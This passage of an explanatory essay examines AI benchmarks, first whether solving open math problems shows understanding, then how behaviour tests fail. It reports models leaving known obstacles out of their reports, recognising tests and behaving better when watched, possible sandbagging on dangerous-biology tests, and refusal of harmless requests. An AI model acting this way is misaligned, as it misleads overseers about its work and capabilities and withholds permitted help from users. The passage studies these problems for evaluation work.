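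0.8 × 0.25 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.25²) ≈ 0.32.

The puzzle would then show that a leading model beats a small one, but it would be a poor way to choose between two leading models.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

Many mathematicians dispute the idea that unsolved mathematical problems escape this difficulty because solving them is itself valuable work. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and say that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

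They argue that solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of progress because whoever solved it had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. Companies that rush to announce AI solutions often skip much of this work, including properly explaining the new methods and crediting earlier ones, so a theorem can be proved without anyone understanding much more than before.

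The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone agreed. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

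Nguyen may be right that understanding will follow, but a proof checker can't measure understanding. Mathematicians could record which AI proofs led to methods that others later used, but that would take years, and the score would depend on the mathematicians' effort as well as on the model.

### Tests of behaviour

Honesty is harder to test than ability, partly because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. Testers can sometimes tell which by planting an obstacle, such as deleting a spreadsheet that the task needs. They can then check the log to see whether the model discovered that the file was missing, and check whether its final report mentions this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers failures of this kind. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were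 more likely to leave obstacles they knew about out of their reports.

Other kinds of good conduct are hard even to define. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same safety property often ranked models very differently, and some were negatively correlated. They caution that this may be because the properties have several aspects, rather than because the tests are badly made. A single score can also reward bad behaviour. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of refusing dangerous ones, so researchers created separate benchmarks that count refusals of harmless requests. Models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do badly on the other.

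Even a well-defined test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate b when it doesn't suspect a test, recognises a share q of the test items, and behaves perfectly on those. The test will then show a misconduct rate of

(1 − q)b.

With b = 10% and q = 0.9, this is 1%. If a generator supplied 100,000 new instances and a perfect verifier scored them all, the result would still be about 1%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, so the extra instances would only make the wrong figure more precise.

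New items don't stop a model from spotting a test, because it recognises the type of situation, such as a suspiciously tidy set of company files or a convenient opportunity to cheat. A generator that builds every scenario from the same few templates may even make the test easier to spot.

Testers could correct the result if they knew q, but q is hard to measure. If q could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95, an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of 5% to 20%. The usual evidence for q is what the model writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Counting such remarks misses cases in which the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. It also includes cases in which the model mentions a test but would have acted the same way without one.

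GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz says the older model already recognised them often, sometimes without writing this down, and expects future versions always to recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for that prediction, but it is a reason to be cautious about good results on behaviour tests.

Recognising a test matters less for most tests of ability, because knowing that a logic puzzle is a test doesn't help a model solve it. The exception is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. A verifier that marks an answer wrong can't establish whether the model was trying to get it right. Mowshowitz raises the possibility of sandbagging because GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, though he has no direct evidence for it.

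Failures on behaviour tests are usually much more informative than passes. A model that hides an obstacle during a test may well do so in ordinary use, although it might also be treating the scenario as fiction. Six days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Developers can also study how models behave in ordinary use, where there is no staged scenario for the models to recognise. But nobody has planted the obstacles there, so reviewers have to work out from the logs what an honest report would have included. Different models also receive different requests, which makes their rates of misconduct hard to compare.
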